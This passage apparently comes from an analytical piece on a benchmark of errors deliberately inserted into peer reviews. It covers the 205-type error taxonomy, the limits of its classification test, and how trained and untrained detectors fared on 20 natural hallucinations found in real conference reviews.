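The researchers began with nine types from earlier work, including wrong numbers, wrong entities, exaggeration and time errors. Three language models then divided these into ever narrower types. For instance, "number" includes "year discrepancy", which includes "citation year substitution". The researchers kept types from the main model's tree if another model had proposed something similar, and experts reviewed 434 pairs that seemed to overlap. The final tree has 265 entries, 205 of which have no subdivisions.

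The main advantage of the 205 types is control over which errors are inserted. Each type has an instruction for making that error, so a language model can add it to a real review, and the benchmark records what changed. Developers can produce examples of rare errors and see which kinds a detector misses. Models without special training recognized wrong numbers fairly well but exaggeration very poorly.

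But the classification test uses only the original nine types, so it can't show whether anyone can tell the 205 apart. Even with nine types, the best model without special training chose the right one only about 35% of the time when given a faulty sentence and evidence from the paper, and GPT-5.2 did so 31% of the time. A small Qwen model reached 86% after training on the benchmark's own data. A larger trained model lost at most 5 points of accuracy when a different language model inserted the errors. The categories and instructions stayed the same, though, so the trained models may have learned the scheme's conventions more than a general skill.

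A scheme with more types can still lose distinctions that other schemes make. Under the nine types, answer C's "three months" is a number error. The repair cost in answer E could be an entity error, which includes inserted noun phrases, or an attribution failure, which includes facts presented without a source. These labels don't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. The narrower types recover some of this distinction by separating substituted years from fabricated ones, but the test doesn't score them. The scheme also has no type for a vague review that would fit any paper. Lin and colleagues dropped the category "other" because they couldn't write instructions for inserting errors of that kind.

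Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference and found only 20 natural hallucinations. A detector trained on the inserted errors caught all 20, but it also flagged about 252 reviews in which the experts had found nothing. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 and raised about three false alarms. In a separate check of 200 passages that the trained detector had flagged, experts confirmed only 11. Some of the false alarms occurred where reviewers had quoted exaggerated claims from the papers.

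Twenty natural errors are too few to show whether the 205 detailed types match the mistakes that reviewers make. Even if each error belonged to a different type, 185 types would have no natural example in that set.
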